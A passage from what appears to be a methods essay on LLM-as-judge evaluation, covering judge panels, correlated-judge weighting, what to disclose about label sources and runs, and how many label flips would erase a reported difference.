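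The remaining option for these tasks is a panel of judges. Google's guidance suggests that comparing at least two models can reveal a decline in grading quality without immediate human review. This is reasonable as an early warning. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This stops several similar models from dominating a panel, but it can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes. Results should therefore be reported as a named set of judges preferring A to B, not as an accuracy or a pass rate.

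### What to disclose

A score should be published with details of who wrote the questions, wrote the answer keys and graded the answers, including the models' versions and any known family links. The report should also include how many questions were discarded and why, how much the results varied between runs, and how rotating the roles affected them. For the human-marked sample, it should give the sample's size, how the answers were chosen, and how often the judge passed each candidate's right and wrong answers. The raw and corrected scores should appear side by side, with margins of error that include the uncertainty from the human sample.

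*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) is a good example of openness about where labels come from. It discloses that human experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality cases in its test, and that a model calibrated on those experts labelled the other 39. Readers can therefore tell that most of its agreement figures measure agreement with another model. The paper also states that every model came from one family and that each pass rate came from a single run.

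It also helps to report how many labels would have to change to erase a result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* reports this for three comparisons between experimental conditions. In two of them, it would take 21 and 50 changes to bring the difference to zero. In the third, it would take only seven changes among 600 labels, so a judge that got slightly more than 1% of the labels wrong could have produced the difference.
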